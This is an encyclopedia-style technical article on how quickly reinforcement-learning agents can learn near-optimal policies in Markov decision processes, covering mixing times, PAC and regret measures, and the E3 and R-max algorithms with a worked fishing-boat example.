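# Polynomial-time and exponential-time learning of near-optimal policies in reinforcement learning, and the results that separate them

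## Markov decision processes, policies and the cost of learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. It repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. At the start, it does not know what its actions do. A central question in the theory is how long the agent must act, and how much it must compute, before it earns nearly as much reward as it could with full knowledge of its environment.

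The time an agent needs to learn a near-optimal policy varies greatly from one kind of problem to another. Early results for general problems guaranteed only that the agent would eventually behave optimally, with no limit on how long that might take. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave algorithms for which the number of actions taken and the amount of computation grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, studied agents that do not know all the actions open to them. Such an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in polynomial time, may need exponential time, or can never learn one, depending on how easily it discovers new actions.

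### The model, and a boat

Most of this theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P and rewards R. P(s, s′, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, s′, a) is the reward for that transition. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before. A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on what the agent has seen so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state.

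In a simple example of an MDP, a fishing boat works on one of two grounds, poor or rich. Each day on the poor ground, the crew can either fish, which earns 1 and keeps the boat there, or scout, which earns 0 and has a one-in-ten chance of moving the boat to the rich ground. Once there, the boat stays for good and earns 3 a day whatever the crew does. This MDP has two states and two actions, and is adapted from a one-action example that Kearns and Singh use. The boat starts on the poor ground, and the crew must decide whether to fish or scout.

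That depends on how one adds up the reward, and there are three common ways.

The *T-step average reward* is the expected total reward over T steps, divided by T. Always fishing gives 1 for every T. Under constant scouting, the chance that the boat is still on the poor ground on day t is 0.9^(t−1), so over T days it spends an expected 10 × (1 − 0.9^T) days there and earns 3 on each of the others. The average is 0.54 for T = 5, 1.05 for T = 10 and 2.70 for T = 100. It approaches 3 as T grows, coming within 0.1 at T = 300. Constant scouting therefore earns less than always fishing over a week, but nearly three times as much over a year.

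*Discounted reward* runs over an unlimited future but multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Rewards much further off than 1/(1−γ) steps hardly count. Always fishing is worth 1/(1−γ). Let v be the value of scouting until the boat finds the rich ground, which is itself worth 3/(1−γ). Today's scouting earns nothing, and tomorrow the boat is on the rich ground with probability 0.1 and back where it began otherwise, so

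v = γ × (0.1 × 3/(1−γ) + 0.9 × v).

For γ = 0.9, this gives v = 14.2, compared with 10 for fishing. For γ = 0.5, it gives v = 0.55, compared with 2 for fishing. The two policies have equal value at γ = 5/6.

In the *episodic finite-horizon* setting, the environment resets after each episode of fixed length H, and the agent maximises the expected total reward within an episode. Suppose a fishing season lasts ten days. The best policy can be found by working backwards from the last day. With k days left on the poor ground, fishing to the end earns k. Scouting once, then fishing if the scouting fails, earns an average of 0.1 × 3(k−1) + 0.9 × (k−1), or 1.2(k−1), which is larger only when k exceeds 6. Scouting remains the better choice with seven to ten days left when each comparison uses the best continuation. So the crew should scout for the first four days and, if it has found nothing, fish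 for the rest of the season. This earns 11.8 on average, compared with 10 for always fishing and 10.5 for always scouting. No stationary policy that commits to one action can match it, because the best action depends on the time left. In discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, by contrast, some stationary policy is always optimal.

### Planning and learning

The calculations above are examples of planning, which means finding a good policy when the model is known and requires no interaction with the environment. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard planning method, value iteration, for discounted problems. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state and updates all the guesses together in each pass. The new value of a state is the maximum, over all actions, of the immediate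 reward plus γ times the expected old value of the next state. Each pass covers every combination of state, action and next state, so it takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, and it multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

A learner has no such table. A new crew on the boat knows neither the odds that scouting will succeed nor what the rich ground pays. Fishing is safe but teaches the crew nothing about scouting. If it scouts and fails ten days running, it can't tell whether scouting works one time in ten and it was unlucky, or whether scouting never works. At odds of one in ten, it would need 29 days of scouting to have a 95 percent chance of finding the rich ground, and at one in a thousand it would need 2,995. It gives up a day's catch for each day it scouts. A planner doesn't face this trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because it already knows the odds and the rewards.

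Learning has costs of different kinds, which the literature counts separately.

Steps of play are the actions an agent takes in its environment, each starting in the state where the last one ended. A sample is an observed outcome of taking an action in a state, consisting of the next state and the reward. An agent without a simulator gets one sample per step. The number of samples and steps can differ when the learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random outcome for any state and action on request. For example, a crew that has reached the rich ground can never go back, so it sees at most one successful scouting trip, but a learner with a simulator can sample the scouting trip ten thousand times. In either setting, sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that learning needs, ignoring computation.

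Computational complexity is the number of operations that learning needs, with each interaction counted as one. It is therefore at least as large as the sample complexity, and it can be much larger because a learner may have enough data to determine the best policy but no fast way to compute it.

### How fast is fast

Theorists compare these quantities by how fast they grow with the problem's size, n. A quantity is polynomial if it stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. It is exponential if it grows like 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. Quasi-polynomial growth, in which n is raised to a fixed positive power of log n, is faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential.

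| n | n³ (polynomial) | n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2,100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 420,000 | about 1.05 million |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 3.9 billion | about 1.1 million billion |

At a million steps a second, the bottom row takes an eighth of a second, a little over an hour, and 36 years. In the top row, where n = 10, the quasi-polynomial running time is the highest, and the exponential one overtakes it only after n = 16. Growth rates describe large n, which can mean inputs too large for any computer to store. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables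 and clauses. The theorem is very important to complexity theory, but it doesn't help anyone solve formulas in practice.

A polynomial time bound must also specify which quantity it is polynomial in. Take a robot with 20 on-off sensors whose state is their combined reading. It has 2^20 states, about a million, and each additional sensor doubles that number. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of sensors. This is common in planning, because people usually describe problems by their features instead of listing every state. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains, a fully observed MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but with a compact description, even planning without randomness is PSPACE-complete. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete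 problems.

The discount factor raises a similar problem. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error of value iteration after k passes is at most γ^k/(1−γ). By this bound, 66 passes are enough to get every value to within 0.01 when γ = 0.9, 917 when γ = 0.99, and 11,508 when γ = 0.999. The number of passes is polynomial in the horizon 1/(1−γ), but it is exponential in the number of digits needed to write γ, because each extra nine multiplies it by more than ten.

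Some running-time bounds also depend on the length of the numbers in the input. A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and solving an MDP can be written as one. The older polynomial-time methods for linear programs are weakly polynomial. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that this means the bound involves the number of constraints, the number of variables and L, the number of bits in the data, so longer numbers may require more arithmetic operations as well as slower ones. In a strongly polynomial method, the number of operations does not depend on L. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released such a method for linear programs on 24 November 2026, which settled one of the main open questions in optimisation. The number of operations needed for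 exact planning in an MDP can therefore depend only on the states and actions, regardless of how many decimals the probabilities have or how close γ is to 1. Ye's earlier strongly polynomial result for MDPs required a fixed discount factor.

Bounds for learning depend on more quantities than bounds for planning, including how close to optimal the agent must come and how often it may fail.

### What a bound claims

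An upper bound on the cost of learning guarantees that some algorithm stays within the bound on every problem in a given class. A lower bound means that every algorithm reaches or exceeds the bound on some problem in the class. An impossibility result is stronger, because it means that every algorithm fails on some problem in the class no matter how long it runs. People can check an upper bound by analysing the algorithm that comes with it, but a lower bound has to cover even algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. Some lower bounds are proved unconditionally, while others are conditional, meaning that they follow from an unproved hypothesis.

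Policy iteration, another planning method, repeatedly computes the value of its current policy and then improves the policy. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) notes that a version which changes the policy in one state at a time can need exponentially many rounds. Linear programming solves the same problems in polynomial time, so the exponential running time of this version is not a lower bound for planning.

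Lower bounds on samples are often unconditional, because they depend on how much information the data contain. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 50 percent of the time from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time takes on the order of 10,000 tosses by any method. In general, detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² observations. Belomestny and colleagues describe how theorists embed this problem in an MDP to show that a learner with a generative model needs, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, on the order of |S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples to find a policy within ε of optimal for discounted reward. Known algorithms match this lower bound.

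The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that his field lacks the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds on the computation needed to solve problems. It relies instead on hypotheses such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. He allowed that some of the stronger hypotheses might be false, but wrote that computer scientists "will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". One he named was the strong exponential-time hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted both it and the weaker exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. This invalidated the proof of every lower bound derived from either one. The bounds themselves may still be true, as Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential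 Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). They are open questions again until someone finds a faster algorithm or a new argument.

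## What counts as learning near-optimal play in polynomial time

Success is harder to define for a learner than for a planner, which only has to output a good policy for a known MDP. A definition for learners must specify the reward to aim for, the range of MDPs in which the learner must succeed, and the quantities its time limit may depend on. Kearns and Singh made most of these choices for ordinary MDPs. Brafman and Tennenholtz extended them to games against an opponent in *R-max* (2002), and Halpern and colleagues adapted them to agents that have yet to discover some of their actions.

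### Why the deadline depends on T

If each scouting trip succeeds with probability p, constant scouting earns the fishing boat an average reward of about 3 − 3/(pT) a day over T days, once T is much larger than 1/p. The average comes within 0.1 of its long-run value of 3 after about 300 days when p is 1/10, and after about 30,000 days when p is 1/1,000.

The MDP has two states and two actions in both cases. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no deadline that depends only on |S|, |A|, ε and δ can guarantee an average close to 3, even for a crew that already knows the MDP completely.

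Kearns and Singh therefore measured how long a policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward. The ε-return mixing time of a policy is the smallest T such that, from every start state and for every t ≥ T, the policy's expected average reward over t steps is within ε of its long-run average. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, constant scouting has a mixing time of 300 days. Always fishing has a mixing time of one day, because it earns its long-run average from the first day.

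The ordinary mixing time of a Markov process is the time its distribution over states takes to settle. Kearns and Singh preferred the return mixing time, which is the time a policy's average reward takes to settle, because it can be much shorter. For example, a policy may quickly reach a group of states that all give the same reward, but take a long time to spread evenly over them.

Let Π(ε,T) be the set of policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. The learner's benchmark, Opt(M,ε,T), is the highest long-run average reward that any policy in this set earns in the MDP M. For the boat, with ε = 0.1 and only stationary policies allowed, the benchmark is 1 for every T below 300 and 3 from then on. Halpern and colleagues also allow policies that depend on the past, which adds benchmark values between 1 and 3. For example, scouting once and then fishing forever has a long-run average of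 1.2 and mixes in 12 days, so the set includes it from T = 12. A learner with little time is therefore compared only with policies that quickly get close to their long-run average reward.

The learner can't know in advance which T its environment requires, so Kearns and Singh run the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. If the algorithm needs P(T) steps when given T, all the runs up to that T take at most T × P(T) steps together, which is polynomial if P is. The learner then has to keep playing well for long enough to make up for the poor early runs.

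A bound that is polynomial in T can still allow learning to take a very long time. For example, suppose a corridor has 21 states and a reward at the far end, and each step forward succeeds with probability one half, while each failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Reaching the reward takes as many steps as it takes coin tosses to get 20 heads in a row, about 2.1 million on average. Each extra state roughly doubles this. A learner that needs millions of steps here may still count as a polynomial-time learner, because T is in the millions too. Under this definition, a learner is slow only if it takes much longer than a player who already knows the MDP.

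### Traps and the choice of start state

A policy's long-run average can depend on where it starts. Always fishing earns 1 a day when it starts at the poor ground and 3 when it starts at the rich one. Brafman and Tennenholtz, and later Halpern and colleagues, define a policy's value U(π) as the minimum over all start states, so always fishing is worth 1. Their mixing time is the time after which the average is never more than ε below that minimum.

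Suppose the boat's MDP also has a third state, a wreck, which the boat never leaves and where it earns nothing. Every policy earns zero when it starts in the wreck, so U(π) is zero for every policy and Opt(M,ε,T) is zero for every ε and T. A policy that never catches a fish therefore meets the benchmark. This holds even if the boat cannot reach the wreck from where it starts, because the minimum runs over every state in S.

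Brafman and Tennenholtz had a good reason not to use a benchmark based on the start state, because no learner could reliably meet it. Suppose two unmarked channels lead out of a harbour, one to rich fishing ground and the other to a wreck, and neither allows a return. However a crew without a chart chooses, there is a version of the map on which it ends up at the wreck with probability at least one half. No learner can therefore guarantee the best value available from the harbour with probability greater than one half. Brafman and Tennenholtz concluded that their results matter mainly when the agent can get from each state to every other, since the best long-run average reward is then the same from every state.

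For discounted reward, Kearns and Singh gave a different guarantee. Their algorithm halts in some state i and outputs a policy whose expected discounted reward from i is within ε of the best possible from i. Suppose the crew can hit a reef from either fishing ground. If the algorithm halts while the boat is afloat, its policy must be near-optimal from there, which generally means avoiding the reef. The minimum over start states does not require this. But the guarantee covers only what happens from the halting state onwards, so if the boat has already hit the reef, any policy satisfies it, because the best possible reward from the wreck is zero.

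A discounted benchmark must make some allowance for early losses, because discounting gives the first steps the most weight and later play cannot make up for them. Under an average-reward benchmark, a learner can make up for a poor start by playing well for long enough.

Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, describe this guarantee as one in a series of definitions. Fiechter's earlier definition assumed that the agent could return to a fixed start state for every trial. Kearns and Singh noticed that this assumption was unnecessary because, in a long enough run through finitely many states, the agent must visit some state repeatedly, and that state can serve as the starting point.

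### The full definition

A definition of learning has to cover a range of MDPs, because if a learner had to succeed in only one, its designer could build in the optimal policy. Halpern and colleagues call an MDP compatible with the agent's knowledge if it agrees with everything the agent knows. If the crew knows only that there are two fishing grounds and two actions, and that the highest reward for a day is 3, the compatible MDPs include one in which scouting succeeds once in a million trips and another in which fishing takes the boat to the rich ground.

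Prior knowledge makes the task easier because it leaves fewer MDPs that the agent could be facing. An impossibility result is therefore stronger if it holds even for an agent that knows a lot, and an algorithm is more useful if it requires little knowledge. Halpern and colleagues prove their impossibility results even for agents that know the number of states and actions, while their algorithm works without knowing either number.

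An agent can learn to play near-optimally, given what it knows, if the following holds:

For all ε > 0, δ > 0 and T, and every start state s, there is a learning rule π such that, for every compatible MDP M, there is a time t_M for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

U_M(s, π, t) ≥ Opt(M,ε,T) − ε for all t ≥ t_M.

Here U_M(s, π, t) is the average reward over the first t steps in M, starting from s. The probability allows for bad luck, such as a run of unrepresentative outcomes that leads the learner to settle on a poor policy. Kearns and Singh prove a version for the reward the agent actually earns, whereas Halpern and colleagues state theirs for expected reward.

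The definition quantifies over the learning rule before M, so a single rule has to work in every compatible MDP, though it can react to what it observes. If M came first, the definition would be trivial, because one could pick the best policy for each MDP separately. The time t_M comes after M and may depend on it in any way. So far, the definition guarantees only that the agent eventually succeeds.

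To learn in polynomial time, the agent must meet a deadline t_M = f(T, |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ), where f is the same polynomial for all compatible MDPs. Learning in exponential time is defined the same way, but with an exponential f. A bound of T³|S|² is polynomial, but T^|S| is not, because its exponent grows with the number of states. Since f is the same for every MDP, the odds of a successful scouting trip can affect the deadline only through T. If scouting works once in a million trips and ε is 0.1, constant scouting is included in the benchmark only when T reaches 30 million. For smaller values of T, the crew only has to match what quicker policies earn.

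The average includes the days the agent spent learning. A crew that earns nothing for its first 1,000 days and 3 a day after that reaches an average of 2.9 on day 30,000. Brafman and Tennenholtz explain that, in general, an agent has to exploit what it has learned for about R_max/ε times as long as it spent learning, where R_max is the largest possible reward. This lengthens the deadline but keeps it polynomial.

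The five arguments of f do not include R_max, although Kearns and Singh's bound depends on it. Leaving it out is harmless as long as all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because multiplying every reward by a thousand has the same effect as dividing ε by a thousand. The function f counts only steps of play, whereas Kearns and Singh also prove a polynomial bound on computation.

### Counting mistakes

Other authors measure learning differently, and a learner can do well on one measure and badly on another.

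Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a count of non-optimal steps for discounted problems. A step counts as a mistake if the learner's expected discounted reward from then on is more than ε below the best possible from its current state. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of mistakes stays below a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1−γ) and R_max. The polynomial doesn't include a mixing time because the discount factor already sets a horizon.

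A PAC-MDP learner may make mistakes at any time, perhaps because it first reaches some state after a million steps, but it cannot go on making them forever. The five-argument definition does allow endless mistakes. For example, in a single state with two actions whose rewards are 3 and 0, a learner that chooses the worse action every thirtieth step averages at least 2.9. It is therefore near-optimal for ε = 0.1, but it makes infinitely many mistakes by Kakade's count.

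Kakade's count also penalizes traps lightly. The crew makes a mistake when it enters the wrong channel, but after the wreck every policy is optimal, so the count stops rising.

A limit on mistakes implies a limit on the average loss, which is the average gap between the best value of each state the learner visits and the discounted reward it then collects. Strehl and Littman prove this by noting that one mistake adds at most v_max = R_max/(1−γ) to the total loss. If R_max is 3 and γ is 0.9, v_max is 30, so 1,000 mistakes add at most 30,000 to the total, or 0.1 to the average over 300,000 steps. After a small adjustment for the end of the run, a bound on mistakes of size ε that holds with probability 1 − δ gives an average loss of at most 3ε with probability 1 − 2δ. The bound on average loss requires a longer run.

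### Regret

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with optimal play. Researchers usually study it in episodic problems, where it is the gap between the optimal value and the value of the learner's policy in each episode, summed over all episodes. Large mistakes therefore add more to regret than small ones.

When rewards and transitions can depend on the step within the episode, worst-case regret over K episodes of length H must grow at least in proportion to √(H³|S||A|K). Several algorithms came within logarithmic factors of this lower bound. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, were the first to match it up to a constant, for sufficiently large K. The average regret per episode then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

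*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) relates regret to a limit on the number of ε-mistakes, counted by episode. Low regret does not imply such a limit. A learner that plays the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and optimally in all others, makes only about √K mistakes in K episodes. If each mistake adds at most 1 to the regret, the regret grows with K at the best possible rate, but there is no limit on the number of mistakes. Real algorithms can behave somewhat like this, because many regret-minimising methods slowly widen their confidence intervals over time, which makes them retry every action infinitely often.

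A limit on mistakes can also be converted into a limit on regret, but a much looser one. Suppose a learner makes at most 1/ε² mistakes, losing at most 1 on each, and loses at most ε in every other episode. Its regret over K episodes is then at most 1/ε² + εK. With ε = 0.01 and a million episodes, that is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, whereas √K is only 1,000. The best choice of ε gives regret of order K^(2/3), and only for a number of episodes chosen in advance. If the learner goes on longer, it may keep losing up to ε per episode, since many algorithms of this kind stop learning once they are good enough. A weaker limit on mistakes gives an even weaker limit on regret. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) converts the limit for delayed Q-learning, which grows like 1/ε⁴, into regret that grows like the total number of steps to the power 4/5.

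Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can combine a finite limit on small mistakes with expected regret that grows more slowly than K. Consider two slot machines that pay out 60 and 50 percent of the time. A learner with a finite limit on mistakes must at some point be likely to stop trying the worse machine. Suppose that machine instead pays out 70 percent of the time. By bad luck, the early results may look the same, so there is some fixed chance that the learner abandons the better machine for good. It then loses 0.1 per round, and its expected regret grows in proportion to K.

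The conflict disappears if regret only has to be low with high probability. Dann and colleagues defined a stronger condition, Uniform-PAC, and gave an algorithm that meets it. The condition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single algorithm stays within a polynomial limit on mistakes for every ε at once. Such an algorithm converges to optimal play with that probability. If its limit on mistakes grows like 1/ε², its regret grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors.

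### Returning one good policy

In many applications, such as training a robot in a laboratory, an engineer may care only about the final policy and not about the reward lost during learning. The learner then explores for some number of episodes and returns one policy, which must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) calls this PAC for best-policy identification and distinguishes it from the limit on mistakes, which it calls PAC for exploration. Many authors write just "PAC" for one or the other.

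The agent can turn such a policy into near-optimal play by following it in every later episode. It still loses up to ε in each one, so if finding the policy takes about 1/ε² episodes, the calculation that gave K^(2/3) also applies here.

In the other direction, a learner with low regret can produce a good policy by picking one at random from those it has played. If the learner's average loss per episode is m, the expected loss of the random pick is also m, and by Markov's inequality the chance that the loss exceeds ε is at most m/ε. This requires every episode's start state to come from the same distribution. If an adversary can choose each start state, as the regret bound of Jin and colleagues allows, a policy that did well in past episodes may do badly in the next.

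*Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the average loss has to fall below εδ to bring the chance of failure below δ. When regret over K episodes grows like √K, this takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(εδ)². Reducing δ from one in three to one in a million therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about 100 billion.

### Raising confidence by repetition

A better method is to repeat the whole experiment. If one run returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 2/3, the chance that 14 independent runs all fail is at most (1/3)^14, or about one in five million. The number of runs needed to bring this chance down to δ grows only like log(1/δ).

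The learner must still find out which of the 14 policies is good. It can run each one for many test episodes and keep the one with the highest average reward. If the reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, about 900 test episodes per policy are enough to estimate all 14 values to within 0.1, with less than a one-in-two-million chance of error. The chosen policy is then at most 0.2 worse than the best of the 14. The whole procedure uses 14 times the original exploration plus about 12,600 test episodes, and its total chance of failure is below one in a million.

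*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives the general version, which multiplies the amount of exploration by log(1/δ) and adds a term for the tests of order (H²/ε²) × log²(1/δ), independent of the number of states and actions. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same idea for average reward, with 3·log(1/δ) repetitions, under an assumption that makes each policy's long-run average easy to estimate.

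Returning an ε-optimal policy takes at least on the order of H³|S||A|·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes in the worst case, so some logarithmic dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues match this bound up to a constant in some regimes. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finds a factor of log(1/δ) in nearly all bounds of this kind published since 2018.

Repetition works only if the agent can start each run afresh, through a reset or a simulator. Without one, if the boat is wrecked in the first run, it is still wrecked at the start of the other 13. Kearns and Singh's algorithm has no resets and gets its logarithm another way. It takes each action in a state many times before relying on its estimates, and the chance that an average of independent outcomes is far off falls exponentially with the number of outcomes. This works because an action's outcome has the same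 distribution on every visit to the state.

Each run must also succeed with some fixed probability, within a number of steps that does not depend on δ. This condition can fail when the agent has to discover a new action and each failed attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed. Starting again doesn't help, because the earlier failures still lower the chance of success. Halpern and colleagues show that in such cases the time needed can grow as a power of 1/δ, or exponentially in 1/δ. Their definition allows a polynomial in 1/δ, as do the main theorems of Kearns and Singh and Brafman and Tennenholtz, so it still counts the first case as polynomial time. The PAC-MDP condition is stricter, since it allows only a polynomial in log(1/δ).

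## Why a fully observed finite problem can be learned in polynomial time

An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs and 400 transition probabilities. Without a simulator, an agent has to reach a state before it can try actions there, and at first it doesn't know how to get there. Some states may be so hard to reach that the agent cannot collect enough samples of them in a reasonable time. Polynomial-time learning is still possible because these states have little effect on the return. If even the policy most likely to reach a state rarely gets there within T steps, no policy can collect much reward there in that time.

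### Known states

Kearns and Singh first presented their algorithm E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, in 1998. The agent begins with *balanced wandering*. In a new state it takes an arbitrary action, and in a state it has visited before, it takes the action it has tried least often there. It records each reward and each next state. Once it has tried every action in a state m times, that state counts as known, and the agent stops wandering there.

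The agent cannot wander for long before some state becomes known. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, and m is 1,000, so a state becomes known after 4,000 visits. The agent can make at most 10 × 3,999 = 39,990 visits without any state reaching 4,000, so by the pigeonhole principle the first state becomes known by step 39,991 of wandering. Over the whole run, the agent wanders for at most 40,000 steps, even if those steps are not consecutive.

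The agent may never learn the whole MDP. If the fishing boat's crew wanders in this way, it fishes and scouts about equally often, so it finds the rich ground after about 20 days on average and never returns to the poor one. Only the rich ground becomes known. The crew never gets a good estimate of the odds that scouting succeeds, but it no longer needs one.

### The simulation lemma

The number m has to be large enough for the agent to plan reliably with its model of the known states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million stationary policies, and the agent cannot test them one by one. The simulation lemma shows that a single accurate model predicts the reward of every policy, so the agent doesn't have to test each one.

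Suppose a model has the right rewards, and each of its transition probabilities is within α of the true one. Brafman and Tennenholtz compare it with the real MDP by changing one step at a time. Run a policy for T steps with the true probabilities. Then use the model's probabilities on the first step only, then on the first two steps, and so on until all T steps use the model. Each change alters the probabilities of the |S| possible next states by at most |S|α in total, so T changes alter the probabilities of whole paths by at most |S|Tα. No path has an average reward above R_max, so

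error in the T-step average reward ≤ |S| × T × R_max × α.

If α is ε/(|S|·T·R_max), the error is at most ε for every policy. With 10 states, T = 20, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, each transition probability has to be accurate to within 1/2,000.

The original lemma required more accuracy, with α of the order of the square of that number, or one in four million. The square arises because Kearns and Singh's proof sets aside all transitions with probability below √α and allows a relative error of up to √α in the rest. Estimating a probability to within α takes about 1/α² samples, so E3's m grows like (|S|·T·R_max/ε)⁴, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ in this example before constants and logarithms.

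### Explore or exploit

When the agent reaches a known state, it plans with a reduced model. The model keeps the known states and merges all the others into one state that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave. Because rewards are never negative, a policy earns at least as much reward in the real MDP as it would in an exact version of this model.

The central lemma of E3 guarantees that, from any known state and for any α, either some policy that stays among the known states has a T-step average reward within α of the best possible, or some policy has a chance of at least α/R_max of reaching an unknown state within T steps.

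To prove this, take the best T-step policy in the real MDP and divide its possible paths into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If the paths that stay account for all but α of its average reward, the agent can earn nearly as much without leaving. Otherwise the paths that leave contribute at least α. Since no path averages more than R_max, the policy leaves the known states with probability at least α/R_max.

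Suppose the fishing crew knows everything about the poor ground from an old logbook, including the one-in-ten chance that scouting takes the boat somewhere new, but nothing about what lies beyond. For T = 5, the best possible average is 1 a day, which the crew can get by fishing on the poor ground. For T = 100, the best average is about 2.7, but fishing there still yields only 1. The other 1.7 must come from paths that leave the poor ground, and no path averages more than 3, so some policy leaves with a probability of at least 0.57. A crew that scouts every day will almost certainly leave.

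The agent finds both policies by value iteration, once with the estimated rewards and once with a reward only for reaching the extra state. If the exploration policy reaches the extra state with probability at least ε/(2R_max), the agent follows it for up to T steps. Otherwise it exploits. The agent computes this probability from its own model, so it doesn't need to know in advance how much reward is possible.

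E3 explores by following a plan of up to T steps towards an unknown state. Without such a plan, an agent that explores by taking single random actions can take exponentially long to reach the end of a corridor called the combination lock.

The agent wanders for at most |S||A|m steps. Each attempt to explore takes at most T steps and succeeds with probability at least ε/(2R_max), so the agent needs about 2R_max/ε attempts, on average, for each success. In the example this is 20 attempts of 20 steps, or 400 steps for each new sample. Kearns and Singh divide the failure probability δ equally among three kinds of failure: an inaccurate model, too many failed explorations, and low rewards during exploitation. Standard bounds on independent trials add only logarithmic factors. Planning takes little computation, since one run of value iteration uses about |S|²|A|T operations, or 8,000 in the example.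 Every factor is polynomial, so E3 learns in polynomial time.

### R-max

E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting is a problem in games, because an opponent influences where the agent goes and can block planned exploration. Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, R-max, does not make this choice. Its agent always follows the best policy in a model that assigns the maximum reward to anything the agent has not yet tried often enough. For MDPs, Halpern and colleagues restate the algorithm essentially as follows.

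```
R-max(|S|, |A|, Rmax, T, ε, δ)

K1 := max( ⌈4|S|·T·Rmax/ε⌉³ , ⌈−6·ln³(δ/(6|S||A|²))⌉ ) + 1

M' := a model with the states in S and a dummy state d, in which
      every action in every state leads to d and pays Rmax

repeat until every pair (s, a) is known:
    π' := the best T-step policy in M' from the current state
    follow π' for T steps, or until a pair (s, a) reaches K1 tries
    if a pair (s, a) has just reached K1 tries:
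        mark (s, a) as known
        in M', give (s, a) its observed rewards and
        transition frequencies
```

The fishing crew starts with the optimistic assumption that fishing and scouting each yield 3 a day for ever. If it happens to fish first, it fishes K1 times and then records in its model that fishing yields 1 a day. Scouting still looks worth 3 a day, so the crew scouts until it finds the rich ground or has tried K1 times. If scouting never works, the crew goes back to fishing for good, having lost K1 days' catch.

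The proof resembles that of E3's lemma. Suppose for the moment that the model is exactly right about the known pairs. It overstates the value of everything else, so the value it predicts for π′ is at least the best possible value in the real MDP. On paths that avoid unknown pairs, π′ earns exactly what the model predicts. On the other paths the prediction is too high by at most R_max on average. Therefore

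average reward of π′ ≥ best possible average − R_max × (chance of trying an unknown pair within T steps).

If π′ falls short of the best possible average by α, its chance of trying an unknown pair is at least α/R_max. The agent is therefore always exploring, exploiting or both, though it doesn't know which. The argument also works against an opponent, because an opponent that keeps the agent away from unknown pairs keeps it where the model is right, and there the agent earns at least what it planned to earn. The simulation lemma then bounds the effect of the model's small errors on known pairs.

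### How large the polynomial is

With 10 states, 4 actions, T = 20, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term of K1 is

(4 × 10 × 20 × 1 / 0.1)³ = 8,000³ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹.

The second term is only about 5,800 for δ = 0.05, so it doesn't affect K1. R-max treats a pair as known only after 500 billion tries, and there are 40 pairs, which makes 2 × 10¹³ tries. A robot that acts ten times a second would need 65,000 years, not counting the steps between unknown pairs. Brafman and Tennenholtz also guarantee a reward within 2ε of the benchmark, so an agent that has to come within 0.1 needs ε = 0.05, which multiplies K1 by eight.

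The bound is polynomial, since doubling the number of states multiplies K1 by eight, whereas it would square an exponential bound. But the polynomial bound is no help in deciding how long a robot should train.

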